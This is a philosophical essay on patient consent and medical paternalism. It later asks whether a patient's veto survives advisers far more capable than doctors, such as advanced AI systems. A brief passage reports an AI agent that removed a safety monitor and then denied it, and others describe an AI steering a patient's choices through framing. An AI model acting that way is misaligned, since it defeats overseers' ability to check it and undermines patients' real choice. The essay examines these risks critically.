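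English law would still protect her. Philosophers have defended that result in several ways, and Naomi is a hard case for most of them.

### Being right and being the boss

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference from knowing more to having authority over others. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund is a political philosopher and was asking whether the wise should govern, but he also mentions medicine, and says that a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent, not from the doctor's expertise.

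The surgeon's argument assumes that he knows what Naomi should do, and that anyone who knows what a person should do has the right to make her do it. Even if the first assumption is true, it doesn't support the second. A grandmaster watching a chess game in the park may know the best move, but he has no right to play it.

The economist Bryan Caplan debated this with Estlund in Cato Unbound, the online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute. In *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund explained that he did not mean his question to be rhetorical. He thought some bosses could answer it, though not by saying "because I know best". Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is still a much better answer than "because there are more of us". That is a fair point against majority rule, but Naomi's claim doesn't depend on numbers. She would say that it is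 her body, and Caplan's reply doesn't address that.

Estlund rejects rule by experts because he thinks a justification of political power has to be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He disqualifies the crazy and the vicious, but not people who are merely mistaken. Even if the pope has a pipeline to God's will, he writes, it doesn't follow that a state may coerce atheists on Catholic grounds. This argument fits Naomi well, since her surgeon's case against her depends partly on theology she rejects. It would not fit a patient who agreed with the surgeon about everything and refused out of stubbornness, because she would have no disagreement to appeal to, yet the law would protect her too.

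Estlund also makes an argument that could help the surgeon's case. He argues that if it would be morally wrong for someone to refuse another person's authority, her refusal may be void, and she is then bound as if she had agreed. His example is someone who owes a friend a lot of help but refuses to clean out a garage under the friend's direction. If Naomi had two small children and it would be wrong of her to leave them without a mother, her refusal might look void too.

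But Estlund limits this argument to authority, which he defines as the power to put people under obligations. He does not extend it to touching people or using their property. If you wrongly refuse to lend me your car, I still have no right to take it. So the surgeon could use this argument to show at most that Naomi has a duty to accept the blood. He would need a further argument to justify giving it to her against her will.

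### When obeying helps you do better

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that knowing better could sometimes give one person authority over another. He revised and defended this theory, the service conception of authority, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). On this view, one person has legitimate authority over another if the other would act better on the reasons she already has by following that person's directives than by trying to work out what to do herself.

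Himma's critique of Raz, *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, sets out two further parts of Raz's theory. The first is that directives should be based on reasons that apply to the people who have to follow them. The second is that a directive replaces a person's own weighing of those reasons instead of being one more reason to weigh. When a mountain guide tells you to turn back, weighing her order against the view from the summit misses the point of having a guide.

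In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) gives the example of a passenger who has a heart attack on a plane. A doctor on board can't perform the resuscitation himself, but he can tell you how to do it. You have a duty to try to save the passenger, and you will do it best by following the doctor's orders, so you should do what he says because he says it. The doctor has authority over you because obeying him helps you do your own duty better, which is a good answer to Estlund's question about what makes the doctor boss.

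Naomi has many reasons to live, and her surgeon is better than she is at keeping people alive. Since he is also right about God, she has no good reason to refuse. He therefore seems to have authority over her by Raz's main test.

Viehoff would reply that Naomi has to be able to recognize the expert. An expert's authority is supposed to make up for Naomi's own unreliability, and it can't if she is just as unreliable at choosing whom to obey. People can judge some experts without sharing their skill, as when they judge a shoemaker by whether the shoes fit. But Viehoff argues that you can test a moral expert's record only against your own moral views, and the same seems true of an expert on God's law. Naomi can therefore recognize her surgeon as an expert on blood loss but not on whether God minds her taking blood. This makes the surgeon's order conditional, like the one on the plane. It tells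 her to take the blood if she has good enough reason to survive.

Viehoff thinks Naomi usually has to be quite a bit better at recognizing experts than at answering the original question to gain by obeying them. This seems too strict. Suppose, for illustration, that Naomi would answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and a true expert would do so 95% of the time. If following the wrong adviser always gave her the wrong answer, she would have to pick the true expert more than 63% of the time to gain by obeying (0.60 / 0.95 ≈ 0.63). But even a useless adviser is right about half the time on yes-or-no questions, so she gains once she can pick the true expert more than 22% of the time, because (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) ≈ 0.22. Viehoff's condition is demanding only where bad advisers are reliably wrong, which may be true of some religious leaders but probably not of most surgeons,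 so it would be risky to rest Naomi's right to decide on her inability to spot an expert.

Raz adds a condition that helps her more. Authority is justified only on matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. His critics call this the independence condition. Most people don't care about choosing the thickness of the electrical cables in their walls, so they lose nothing by following a safety code. But a matchmaker who could reliably find you a happier marriage would still have no authority to choose your spouse.

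Naomi's decision is about stopping a haemorrhage, which looks like a matter for the safety code, but it is also about dying for her religion, which looks more like a decision about marriage. The condition leaves some matters to the person herself but doesn't specify which. Someone who thinks that staying alive is nearly always more important than choosing for oneself could therefore accept everything Raz says and conclude that Naomi should obey.

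Raz also considers the objection that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and the people they rule, such as consent. Naomi and her surgeon have such a bond because she agreed to let him treat her, but she agreed only to treatment without blood.

Even if the surgeon has authority over Naomi, that authority doesn't permit him to use force. In Raz's theory, authority creates a duty to obey, and Viehoff treats when a state may coerce people as a separate question. So one can believe both that Naomi is wrong to ignore her surgeon and that he must still put the needle down. This may be her best reply to Raz, because it works even if the rest of his argument succeeds.

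### A decision that was never the doctor's

The surgeon could also go wrong while doing exactly what Naomi wants. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, illustrates this with two patients who need a feeding tube. Bob has had a stroke. He understands the operation but refuses it because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. Carl lacks capacity. He is confused about where he is, believes conspiracy theories about his doctor, and insists he doesn't want surgery.

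Carl's surrogate might decide against the tube because Carl hates the idea so much. Forcing it on him could be traumatic, and having some say over his own life may be good for him. Groll calls Carl's will "substantially decisive" because it is the deciding factor when the surrogate works out what is good for Carl. Bob's will is "structurally decisive", which means that it settles the matter and his doctor shouldn't be weighing up what is good for him at all.

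Now suppose Bob's doctor tells him that she has decided against the operation because he opposes it. Bob gets what he asked for, but the doctor has treated him like Carl, and he could reasonably answer that the decision was not hers to make.

Groll also explains why being wrong doesn't cancel a patient's authority. If you know that a claim is false, an expert's belief in it gives you no reason to believe it too. But you can have a reason to comply with a demand even when you know it will do no good, because the person making it is entitled to make it. Naomi's refusal is a demand, so even if her surgeon shows that her belief about God is false, he hasn't shown that he may ignore her.

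The philosopher Van Oosterum groups Groll with David Enoch as defenders of an "exclusionary strategy". On this approach, the surgeon isn't entitled to weigh the good that a transfusion would do Naomi, so her right to refuse doesn't have to outweigh it. That explains why the law doesn't become less firm as the benefit gets larger. But Groll has described what it means to have the final say, and someone who doubts that Naomi should have it will still want to know why she does.

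### A low opinion that happens to be true

One possible reason is that overriding Naomi would insult her. Seana Shiffrin, whom Groll quotes, thinks a person acts paternalistically when he takes over something another has authority to do on the ground that he "knows better than the agent" or could do it better, even if he doesn't mean to benefit anyone. Jonathan Quong thinks the paternalist must aim to benefit the other person and must also act on a negative judgement of her ability to manage the matter well. On both accounts, paternalism is objectionable largely because one adult substitutes his judgement for another's.

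Groll's example is Eleanor, who owns a company and wants to ban trans fats from its cafeteria for her employees' good. They all object, though without a very good reason, and she goes ahead anyway. Many people would find this high-handed. If she had banned trans fats to save money, her employees could have complained about the food but not about being treated like children. Zella, another employer, introduces the same ban because her staff ask for it, and that seems fine. Groll suggests that Eleanor is wrong to act on the belief that her employees won't use good judgement, although they are capable of it.

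But Eleanor is right about trans fats. Simply believing something true and well supported about another person isn't an insult. A surgeon doesn't insult patients by knowing more anatomy than they do. If the wrong were holding an unfairly low opinion of someone, there would be no wrong when the opinion was correct.

Shiffrin's account survives this objection because it depends on whose decision it is. If a friend who writes better than you do secretly replaces the wedding speech in your pocket, you can be offended however good the new version is, because the speech was yours. This also means that the insult can't explain why a decision belongs to someone in the first place. Naomi's surgeon slights her if the decision about blood is hers, but we still need to establish whether it is.

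Quong offers more of a foundation by connecting the disrespect with people's status as free and equal citizens who can pursue their own idea of a good life. That status doesn't vary with how well they make decisions. You may know that your neighbour votes foolishly, but that doesn't entitle you to fill in his ballot. English law similarly treats capacity as a threshold. A critic can still ask why the status should protect someone when everybody can see she is about to make a disastrous mistake. Groll calls this "a hard question" and says that answering it would require an account of why autonomy is valuable, which he defers.

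Naomi's case is another problem for these accounts. Her surgeon may not think poorly of her judgement, since she reasons well from what she believes about God. He might want to transfuse her only because he can't bear to watch her die. If the hospital instead forces blood on her because it needs her intensive care bed, nobody has formed a view of her judgement, but she has at least as much to complain about. So an insult to her judgement can make forced treatment worse, but it can't be the main thing wrong with it.

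### The salt and the transfusion

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt at dinner. He appreciates her concern but insists on having it, because it is his body and his life. Her refusal violates his autonomy because he should have the last say over the salt on his dinner, even though salt isn't central to who he is and going without it doesn't stop him from living by his deepest commitments.

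Enoch calls this kind of autonomy sovereignty and distinguishes it from non-alienation, which means being able to live by the commitments one identifies with. He tests the distinction on patients who need blood. The religious patient is a Christian Scientist, but Enoch says the example would work equally well with a Jehovah's Witness.

| Patient | Would a transfusion override her decision? | Would it go against her deep commitments? |
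|---|---|---|
| Awake, refuses because she is anxious about needles | Yes | No |
| Awake, refuses because of her religion | Yes | Yes |
| Unconscious, would have refused from anxiety | No | No |
| Unconscious, would have refused because of her religion | No | Yes |

This explains why people often think that forcing blood on Naomi is worse than forcing it on someone who is frightened of needles and wishes she weren't. It also explains why they think the main problem goes away if the frightened patient faints, but not if an unconscious patient shares Naomi's faith. The unconscious patients in the table are assumed never to have made a decision. A Witness who carries a signed card refusing blood has made one, so she belongs in the second row even when she is unconscious.

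Sovereignty and non-alienation can support different decisions when a patient asks for treatment that conflicts with her convictions. Suppose Naomi is terrified and asks for a blood transfusion, though she believes as firmly as ever that it is forbidden. Enoch thinks it is clear that doctors should treat a patient like this, and he mentions sovereignty as one possible reason. In practice her surgeon would start the transfusion immediately, and no court would expect him to withhold it for the sake of her deeper convictions. So sovereignty fits the rule that doctors follow better than non-alienation does.

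A defence of Naomi's refusal has to work even if she is unwise, inconsistent or wrong, and an appeal to sovereignty does. Its weakness is that someone has to say which decisions are hers. The test can't be how much a decision matters to her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a patient may desperately want the next available kidney but has no right to decide that she gets it. Enoch does get to decide about his salt, even though that is trivial and the kidney could save the patient's life. The difference seems to have something to do with whose body it is.

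### Whose body it is

John Locke wrote that "every Man has a Property in his own Person". If Naomi owns her body, her surgeon needs permission to operate on it for the same reason he would need it to enter her house. An owner can turn away a plumber for a bad reason, even if he knows far more about the pipes than she does. Self-ownership therefore explains why the surgeon's expertise doesn't remove the need for Naomi's permission.

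The idea that patients own their bodies explains other parts of informed consent badly. Ownership seldom obliges other people to tell the owner anything, so it doesn't show why the surgeon must explain the risks of an operation. It could even be an argument against disclosure, since forcing a surgeon to speak might violate his self-ownership. Trespass also doesn't usually come in degrees, but touching a patient's genitals without consent is much worse than touching her cheek. And if "she owns her body" only means that she has the final say over it, the claim repeats what it was supposed to justify.

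Bodily integrity explains those differences of degree better. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin wrote that if his architect ignores him and he dislikes the house, he can always move, but "I cannot move from my body." The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a doctor who examines a man's testicles for cancer without his consent with one who looks carefully at a mole on his cheek from across the desk. Neither examination need interfere with his plans, so a theory concerned only with people's control over their plans would not explain why the first is a serious wrong and the second may be no wrong at all.

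The fact that treatment is done to the patient's own body may also explain why refusal has to meet a lower standard than consent. Suppose a man refuses safe, urgent surgery that would prevent a moderate disability because he has misunderstood a simple fact, and there is no time to correct him. His choice is uninformed, so it is hard to call it autonomous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, medical practice still forbids strapping him to the bed. After *Re T*, an English court might decide that his refusal didn't count, but many people would still hesitate to strap him down, and respect for his reasoning can't explain their hesitation.

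Naomi's surgeon may argue with her, but bodily integrity explains why he may not put a needle in her arm against her will. However, she already has a drip in her arm, which she agreed to for salt water, and he could add blood to the same line without touching her. That would be as bad as using a new needle, so the principle has to cover what goes into her body as well as who touches it. A harder case is the magic wand that the philosopher Dan Brock imagined, which could cure an unwilling patient without cutting the skin. If Naomi refused the wand too, bodily integrity would give the surgeon little reason not to use it. Anyone who thinks he still shouldn't is relying on something closer to Enoch's sovereignty.

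### Keeping doctors in check

The remaining defences of consent concern what happens to patients in general when doctors can overrule them. One is non-domination, the idea that nobody should live under another person's arbitrary control. A servant with a kind master still depends on the master staying kind. Naomi is lying on a trolley among people who know far more than she does, but because she can refuse treatment, she doesn't have to rely on their goodwill. Non-domination also plausibly explains why someone in a medical trial can leave at any point, whatever she agreed to at the start. Unlike most of the other arguments, it gets stronger as the knowledge gap grows.

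The objection is that consent isn't the only way to control doctors. A hospital could have inspectors, an appeals panel and a judge on call, who allowed forced transfusions only under strict public rules. The surgeon's power would then no longer be arbitrary, but Naomi would still seem to have a complaint. A defender of the argument could cite the veterinary nurse S, whose hospital obtained a court order by giving the judge false information, but her case shows only that safeguards sometimes fail.

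Other writers treat consent as a barrier against assault, deceit, coercion and exploitation, since a surgeon who needs a patient's agreement has fewer chances to do these things. Naomi's surgeon is honest and right, but a rule that let him override her would also let other surgeons override their patients when they only believed they were right. This is a good reason to be wary of exceptions. But if the rule exists to prevent bad outcomes, all bad outcomes should count, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that serious harm to someone's health is typically worse than being deceived. The argument also implies that doctors should respect Naomi's refusal and let her die in order to protect other patients from other doctors, though she might reasonably hope that her refusal would count for her own sake.

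Onora O'Neill wrote in 2002 that informed consent matters partly because it "can make a distinctive contribution to the restoration of trust". Patients who trust doctors are more likely to follow advice, sign donor cards and volunteer for research. If word spread that hospitals gave Jehovah's Witnesses blood against their will, some Witnesses would probably avoid hospitals, including many who could have been treated without a transfusion.

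The philosopher Nir Eyal objects that consent seems necessary even when nobody would find out that a doctor had ignored it. Suppose Naomi faints after refusing blood, and her surgeon could give it to her and hide the evidence. If he did, public trust would survive, but he would still seem to have wronged Naomi herself, and not only future patients, however hard the transfusion was to detect. O'Neill claims only that trust is part of the explanation for why consent matters, and this objection does not refute that claim.

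Another version of the trust argument rests on what the patient and doctor have already agreed. Naomi let the surgeon treat her on the understanding that he would not give her a transfusion, so he would betray her by giving her one even if she never found out. This argument fits her case better than almost any other here, but it doesn't explain why it would also be wrong for a stranger, whom she had never trusted with anything, to give her a transfusion.

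### The price in lives

Naomi might live another fifty years if her surgeon ignores her refusal and gives her the transfusion. It would take a few hours and she would hate it, but then she would recover and be glad. Fifty years seems a lot to lose for the right to decide what happens on one evening.

Saying that autonomy is valuable doesn't answer this. Enoch argues in later work that an autonomous life is better, other things being equal, and that people live more autonomously the more control they have. But Naomi will control nothing if she dies, and overriding her decision once tonight would give her fifty years of making her own decisions. The philosopher David Velleman argued similarly that removing the option of euthanasia could increase patients' autonomy by freeing them from family pressure to use it. If the goal is to produce as much autonomy as possible, the surgeon should get the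 blood.

Naomi's defender has to say instead that her authority limits what others may do to her, even when their aim is to give her more autonomy later. Groll's account works this way. It has some intuitive support, because few people think a surgeon may lock her up for a month to make her give up cycling, although that might also add years of free choices to her life.

A supporter of forced transfusion can reply that doctors should override a refusal only when the patient would otherwise almost certainly die, the treatment is quick and safe, and she would almost certainly be grateful. This narrower rule would save Naomi and leave cyclists alone. In a real hospital, the last condition would be the hardest to apply. Naomi's surgeon knows she would be grateful only because that is part of the example. Real doctors would have to predict it, often within an hour, about a stranger whose religion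 they might find absurd. Some Witnesses would also stop coming to hospital, and any resulting deaths would have to be weighed against the lives saved. These are good reasons not to adopt the rule, but they depend on doctors making mistakes and on patients being afraid of doctors.

If the surgeon really does know, and everyone trusts him, Naomi's only remaining arguments are that the decision and the body are hers. Neither depends on his being wrong. But neither shows that her right outweighs fifty years of her life, and someone who isn't persuaded by them will find little else here to change their mind. Enoch thinks a religious patient's autonomy always gives doctors some reason to withhold the blood, but when he compares it with the reason to save her life, he admits that "it's not obvious to me which is the weightier reason".

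## If the adviser were far more capable than any doctor

Naomi's example assumed that her surgeon was right about everything. Real doctors make mistakes, and medical law relies on other doctors to notice them. An AI system might make far fewer mistakes than any doctor, and people might be unable to recognize the ones it still made.

### One refusal, three advisers

In an invented case, Ruth is 71 and has an aneurysm, a bulge in the main artery of her abdomen that could burst and kill her. Her adviser recommends an operation to repair it. The operation carries a 3% risk of death, and recovery takes about three months. Ruth refuses because her husband has dementia, and she is sure that if he goes into a care home for three months, he will never come home.

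With the rest of Ruth's case unchanged, her adviser could be a surgeon, a present-day AI system that has processed her scans and records, or an advanced system whose forecasts have been extremely accurate but whose reasoning no human can check.

| | Surgeon | Present-day AI system | Advanced system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Ruth hears the risks and alternatives that would matter to her, and other surgeons can spot omissions | The same, and perhaps that a machine made the recommendation; doctors can test most of it against the scan and published trials | She gets forecasts she can follow, and should hear that nobody can check the reasoning behind them |
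| Menu of options | Treatments that a responsible body of doctors supports | The same, but software may have narrowed the list first | No body of doctors can judge it |
| Capacity | The law presumes it | The law presumes it | The law presumes it, but the relevant information may be too much for anyone |
| Veto | Holds | Holds | Holds in law, but the system may be able to predict and shape how she uses it |

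A present-day system can affect which options Ruth is offered before she hears any advice. In *Artificial Intelligence, Patient Autonomy and Informed Consent*, a study of British and Californian law, Günther (2024) warns that medical AI can settle questions of value without involving the patient. For example, software that ranks test results by urgency helps decide whom a doctor sees first. If the developers trained Ruth's system to maximize five-year survival, it will rank surgery above waiting for nearly everyone and take no account of her husband. Neil McCulloch's family complained of a value judgement hidden in a cardiologist's choice of options, but the one affecting Ruth would be hidden in a training target that her surgeon may never have seen.

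Günther also points out that patients are normally justified in relying on a human expert's word, and may not notice that a machine has supplied part of the expertise. He compares the uncertainty about these devices to that about innovative treatments, partly because developers may not have tested the devices properly on patients like the one being treated. This is a good reason to tell Ruth about the machine, but it doesn't affect her veto, since whoever operates still needs her permission.

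The advanced system causes more trouble for the menu of treatments that patients are offered. Under *McCulloch*, responsible medical opinion determines what is on the menu, but doctors can't form a responsible opinion about reasoning they can't follow. Courts could restrict the menu to treatments that doctors understand, but patients would then miss some of the best ones. Courts could instead accept the opinions of other AI systems, but ten copies of one model don't provide ten independent opinions, and different models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. The Condorcet jury theorem assumes that voters judge independently, and a second opinion also has little value unless it is independent.

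### A threshold that could rise

The test for capacity doesn't depend on who advises Ruth. She keeps her capacity when a more capable adviser arrives, just as a child who is tall enough for a fairground ride stays tall enough when someone taller joins the queue.

But how high the bar is depends on the information Ruth has to weigh, which under the Mental Capacity Act includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice. A surgeon can foresee a handful of these, but the advanced system might foresee hundreds, such as what the repair will do to her kidneys in eight years, which drugs she will then have to avoid, and how each of these depends on the others. If all of that is relevant, Ruth can't weigh it, and neither can her daughter, her surgeon or a judge. If that disqualified her from deciding, only the machine would be left to decide. Ruth would have lost her veto because her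 adviser had learned more, even though she was as sharp as before.

The English statute prevents this result for a healthy adult, because a person lacks capacity under the Act only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain is the reason she can't decide. Ruth has no such impairment, and even if she had some mild memory loss, it would be hard to blame that for a failure everybody shares. But if she can't weigh what matters, her decision may still be little better than a guess, even if she has legal capacity.

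A better answer is that most of what the adviser can foresee isn't relevant. *Canterbury* and *Montgomery* both limit disclosure to what would matter to the patient. Under the Act, a person counts as understanding something if she can follow a suitable explanation of it, such as one in simple language, and a more capable adviser ought to be better at explaining. So as the adviser learns more, the bar rises only if the things Ruth would care about become too hard for her to understand.

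### Understanding only the outcomes

If Ruth has to understand only the outcomes, as with the stroke tablet that nobody could explain, a better adviser may make her decision easier. The surgeon can give her only odds. The advanced system might forecast that without the operation she will die in about fourteen months, and that with it she will be home in eleven weeks and live another nine years. That forecast is easy to understand. Ruth might still refuse the operation, because she may prefer fourteen months at home with her husband.

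This works less well when there are many outcomes. Suppose the operation has twenty consequences that Ruth would care about, and she can keep five in mind while she decides. The system could choose five from the twenty in 15,504 ways, each giving a different but true summary. Some summaries would probably lead her to accept the operation and others to refuse it. The patient-based standard rightly requires the adviser to choose the consequences that would matter most to her. When a doctor chooses badly, another doctor can tell the court what he left out, but doctors might not be able to do the same for a system far more capable than they are.

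Given a week, Ruth could go through all twenty with her daughter, but she couldn't do that with two thousand. She would then have to rely on the system's judgement of what she cares about, and the evidence so far that machines judge this well is mediocre.

An outcome might also have no description that a human could understand. More time and simpler language would then be useless.

### The ants and the fungus

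In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer argues that an AI system far beyond human intelligence would have options "to which our concepts are an awkward fit at best". No human can give an example of an option that humans couldn't have imagined, so Conitzer supposes that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes short memoirs in the voices of those humans.

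In several of the memoirs, a fungus is killing the ants. In one, the humans may only give the ants information. They can communicate where the food is but can't explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless. In another, the humans may act, but only in ways that ants can recognize. They steer infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. Later, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides what the ants would want if they understood everything, and a human engineer ends up working on spaceships that carry ants at nearly the speed of light so that the ants can watch other colonies develop faster. The results are no better when the humans can act freely but have a badly chosen goal, as when humans who get their satisfaction from killing anteaters start breeding them.

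These arrangements closely resemble parts of medical consent. The humans who only inform are like an adviser who leaves every decision to the patient. A ban on unrecognizable actions is like a rule that patients must understand how each treatment works. The Council does for ants what a preference predictor does for an unconscious patient, but with even less evidence. Conitzer finds none of the arrangements completely satisfactory. He also thinks an ant that could consider what it wanted from a spaceship would hardly be an ant, so he doubts that asking what ants would want from one is meaningful.

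This is too gloomy a picture of medicine. Ants can't understand even that the antifungal would stop the dying. A person can accept "this will kill the fungus and you will live" without knowing any microbiology, so humans in the ants' position could have consented to the drug in the usual way.

The spaceship is the more worrying comparison. Suppose the advanced system offers Ruth an infusion that would repair her artery and also change her experience of other people in a way no human language can describe. A deaf person considering treatment can at least meet people who have gained their hearing, but nobody has had Ruth's infusion. She could agree to let the system do whatever it thinks best, but she would then be choosing who decides while knowing almost nothing about the decision.

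Ruth could still refuse the infusion. Refusing leaves her with an untreated aneurysm, which she understands well. She doesn't know what she is giving up, but people often turn down offers without knowing that. The same capacity test applies to accepting and refusing, and it might be better to use separate tests for treatments beyond human description. Ruth could then refuse the infusion even if she weren't able to give informed consent to it. The argument from bodily integrity already supports protecting some refusals that are less than fully informed.

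Conitzer considers the possibility that the gap never gets that wide. A system might understand every subject only about as well as a gifted person could after a lifetime of study, and people could then still contribute usefully to decisions with enough help. He doubts this, partly because humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be near the limit of intelligence, and partly because people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of studying it. But the quantum example also supports the opposite view, since MRI scanners depend on quantum physics and patients consent to MRI scans every day.

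### Checking what nobody can follow

If Ruth's surgeon gets the 3% risk wrong, another surgeon can contradict him in a second opinion. Ruth can also complain to the General Medical Council, or sue him and have a barrister question him under oath. Testimony from Nadine Montgomery's obstetrician, Dina McLellan, helped Montgomery win her case.

Nobody can check the advanced system's reasoning, but people can compare its forecasts with what happens. If it gives each of 1,000 patients a 90% chance of recovery, about 900 of them should recover, even if they all had different treatments. This is a strong check on forecasts of common outcomes that show up quickly.

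Tracking patients' outcomes is a weak check on rare harms. If n patients have a treatment and none suffers a particular harm, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true risk is below about 3/n. To show that a risk is no greater than 1 in 14,000, the risk of the complication that blinded Maree Whitaker, hospitals would have to follow about 42,000 patients without seeing a case. If the system designs a treatment for Ruth alone, no such group exists. And a harm that takes thirty years to appear will be found too late to warn the people who first agreed to the treatment.

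A system could also behave well where people check and badly elsewhere. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case that people did discover. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its AI agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

Doctors and patients also have human experiences in common. Ruth's surgeon knows what pain feels like and may have a parent with dementia. Conitzer describes a possible AI that knows vastly more than people do but doesn't know what it is like to be human. He compares it to a colour scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and doesn't know what it is like to see red.

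Doctors' guesses about what breast cancer patients value were badly wrong, even though doctors and patients are both human. Their shared humanity may help Ruth more than it helps the surgeon, because after seventy years of reading human faces she may notice that he hesitates or that he wouldn't have the operation himself.

### The babysitter's problem

In *Consent across power differentials*, Ramana Kumar describes a problem that better checking would not solve. A babysitter who knows a child very well can predict what the child will notice, feel and ask for in different settings. She wants to respect the child's wishes, but by arranging the room or choosing her words, she can bring about whatever she treats as a sign of those wishes, perhaps without meaning to. Kumar thinks much of the problem remains even if the powerful party acts out of love.

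The advanced system might know Ruth well enough to predict that she will agree to surgery if the conversation starts with the danger of a burst artery, and refuse if it starts with the care home. Both openings are honest, but by choosing one the system would in effect choose her answer.

If the system could have obtained her agreement, she was able to refuse only because it didn't use that power. Although she has the same veto on paper as every other patient, she is in the position of the servant with the kind master.

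People may not be so easy to steer. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, points out that psychologists have to work hard to find rewordings that reliably change people's choices. The well-known tendency to overvalue what one already owns shrinks as people gain experience of trading. Some researchers found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. For many choices, then, any fair way of putting the question will get about the same answer. Ruth's refusal may well be one of these choices, because it depends on a long marriage.

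But those studies mostly measured the average effect of one message on a crowd. A system that has talked to Ruth every day for years could look for the message that works on her. Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, warns that large-scale nudging by AI could become "a kind of soft totalitarianism". He wants systems that ask questions and help people inquire for themselves, as Socrates did. That would probably be an improvement, although questions can also steer people.

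Kumar doesn't claim to have a solution. He argues that agreeing at the outset isn't enough, because people also need ways to object later, change their minds, and notice things they could not have foreseen. In Ruth's case, his argument favours taking her refusal seriously, because she can still choose the operation next month if the artery holds, but can't undo it once it's done. It also favours having somebody other than the adviser put the choice to her, ideally someone who doesn't know what the adviser recommended.

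He also raises the possibility that wishes are not solid enough to be what advisers should respect. Susan's case gives this some support, since she seems to have had no settled wish about her mastectomy until she met her friend. But a powerful adviser would find this conclusion very convenient.

### Adults as wards

Parents have a four-year-old vaccinated even if she screams, and hardly anyone thinks they have wronged her. If the advanced system is as far ahead of Ruth as the parents are of their daughter, it isn't obvious why Ruth's refusal should count for more than the girl's. It doesn't help to say that all adults would be that far behind the system, because all four-year-olds are that far behind their parents.

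But parents' authority doesn't come from knowing much more than their children. A professor of surgery has no right to decide about her 40-year-old son's operation, even though he will never know as much about surgery as she does. The four-year-old has a guardian because she can't yet understand what the injection is for or keep caring about her health over time. Ruth can do both. Guardianship, like capacity, depends on a threshold, and an adult above it doesn't become a ward because someone else is much cleverer.

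Guardianship of children is also temporary. Part of a parent's job is to raise someone who no longer needs a guardian, whereas Ruth's guardian would be in charge until she died. Parents were once children themselves, and other adults can take a child away from parents who neglect her. If no human could tell whether the system was neglecting Ruth, nobody would know to remove her from its care. Her guardian would also have to override a marriage and decades of commitments, while a four-year-old has very few commitments.

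The comparison is more convincing as a warning about the future. Adults can manage their own lives partly because other adults built the world they live in. Koralus warns that choices may become so complicated and important that people with ordinary attention can no longer act effectively, especially if they compete with others who use AI. Ruth might one day face three hundred treatments and, without a machine, be about as unable to choose among them as a small child would be.

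That would be a strong reason to give her a machine that helps her decide. Bean and colleagues' experiment shows that such help can fail even when the right answer is on the screen, but that is a reason to improve the help. Guardianship would become a serious option only if Ruth still could not understand what would happen to her after hearing the best available explanation.

### Choices that affect everyone

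The advanced system might also recommend that Ruth's town release genetically modified mosquitoes to wipe out dengue fever. Her body is involved, since the mosquitoes may bite her, but so are her neighbours' bodies. If she could veto the release, she would be deciding for them as well.

Giving everyone a veto would make almost any public project impossible. In a town of 10,000 people, if each resident independently had a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that they would all agree would be 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

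The arguments for Ruth's right to refuse surgery don't show what the town should do. Her refusal doesn't raise anyone else's risk of an aneurysm, but if the town refuses the mosquitoes, some residents will catch dengue who would otherwise have stayed well. Somebody's body is at risk either way, so an appeal to bodily integrity can't settle the question. The town needs a fair way to decide, such as a vote, and limits on what the majority may impose on the rest.

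Even a decision about one's own body can affect others, as when a patient's unnecessary antibiotics help resistant bacteria to spread.

Plato argued from the patient to the city, and concluded that both should obey those who know. The public may well have the right to overrule expert machines, but a patient's right to overrule a doctor doesn't establish it. Estlund's question to the expert, "what makes you boss?", was originally about government, and a majority that wants to release the mosquitoes has to answer it too. Nothing in medical law establishes that majority's authority over people who object.

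### Believing the machine

Ruth can keep her right to decide and still wonder whether to believe the forecast. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) discusses when people should accept an AI system's output over human judgement. He argues that some systems are epistemic authorities, meaning sources much better placed than the user to find out the truth about a subject.

Lange rejects the view that such a system's output should replace the user's own reasons for believing something. The argument for that view is that if the system is right more often than Ruth, she will lower her accuracy by mixing in her own opinion. But the system may have missed something the user knows, and its good record may make people think it could not have. AI systems can also shape what people see, which makes errors harder to notice. And users who give up their own reasons may be left with none, since many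 systems give answers without an explanation users can follow.

Lange thinks users should treat the system's output as a weighty reason alongside their own reasons. They should defer to it unless the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have evidence the output probably doesn't reflect. In those cases, they should withhold or reconsider their trust.

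The difference between these two views shrinks as the gap in knowledge grows. Suppose Ruth answers yes-or-no medical questions correctly 60% of the time, and her mistakes are independent of her adviser's. When she disagrees with a surgeon who is right 80% of the time, the surgeon is right in about 73% of cases, so her doubts are worth raising. When she disagrees with a system that is right 99% of the time, the system is right in about 98.5% of cases. Her opinion then adds almost nothing, and any remaining difference between the views depends on Lange's exceptions.

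Some of those exceptions are hard to use with the advanced system. Ruth could learn of recurring errors from its record, but not by examining its reasoning, and the only comparably reliable authority would be another machine. Lange thinks few AI systems now meet his standard, although some narrow tools for reading medical images come close.

So Ruth should probably believe that surgery would give her several more years, but that is little reason to hand over the decision. The system's successful record with arteries doesn't show that it can judge whether nine years with her husband in a care home are better than fourteen months with him at home, so Lange's first exception applies. She may also know things about her marriage that she has never told the system.

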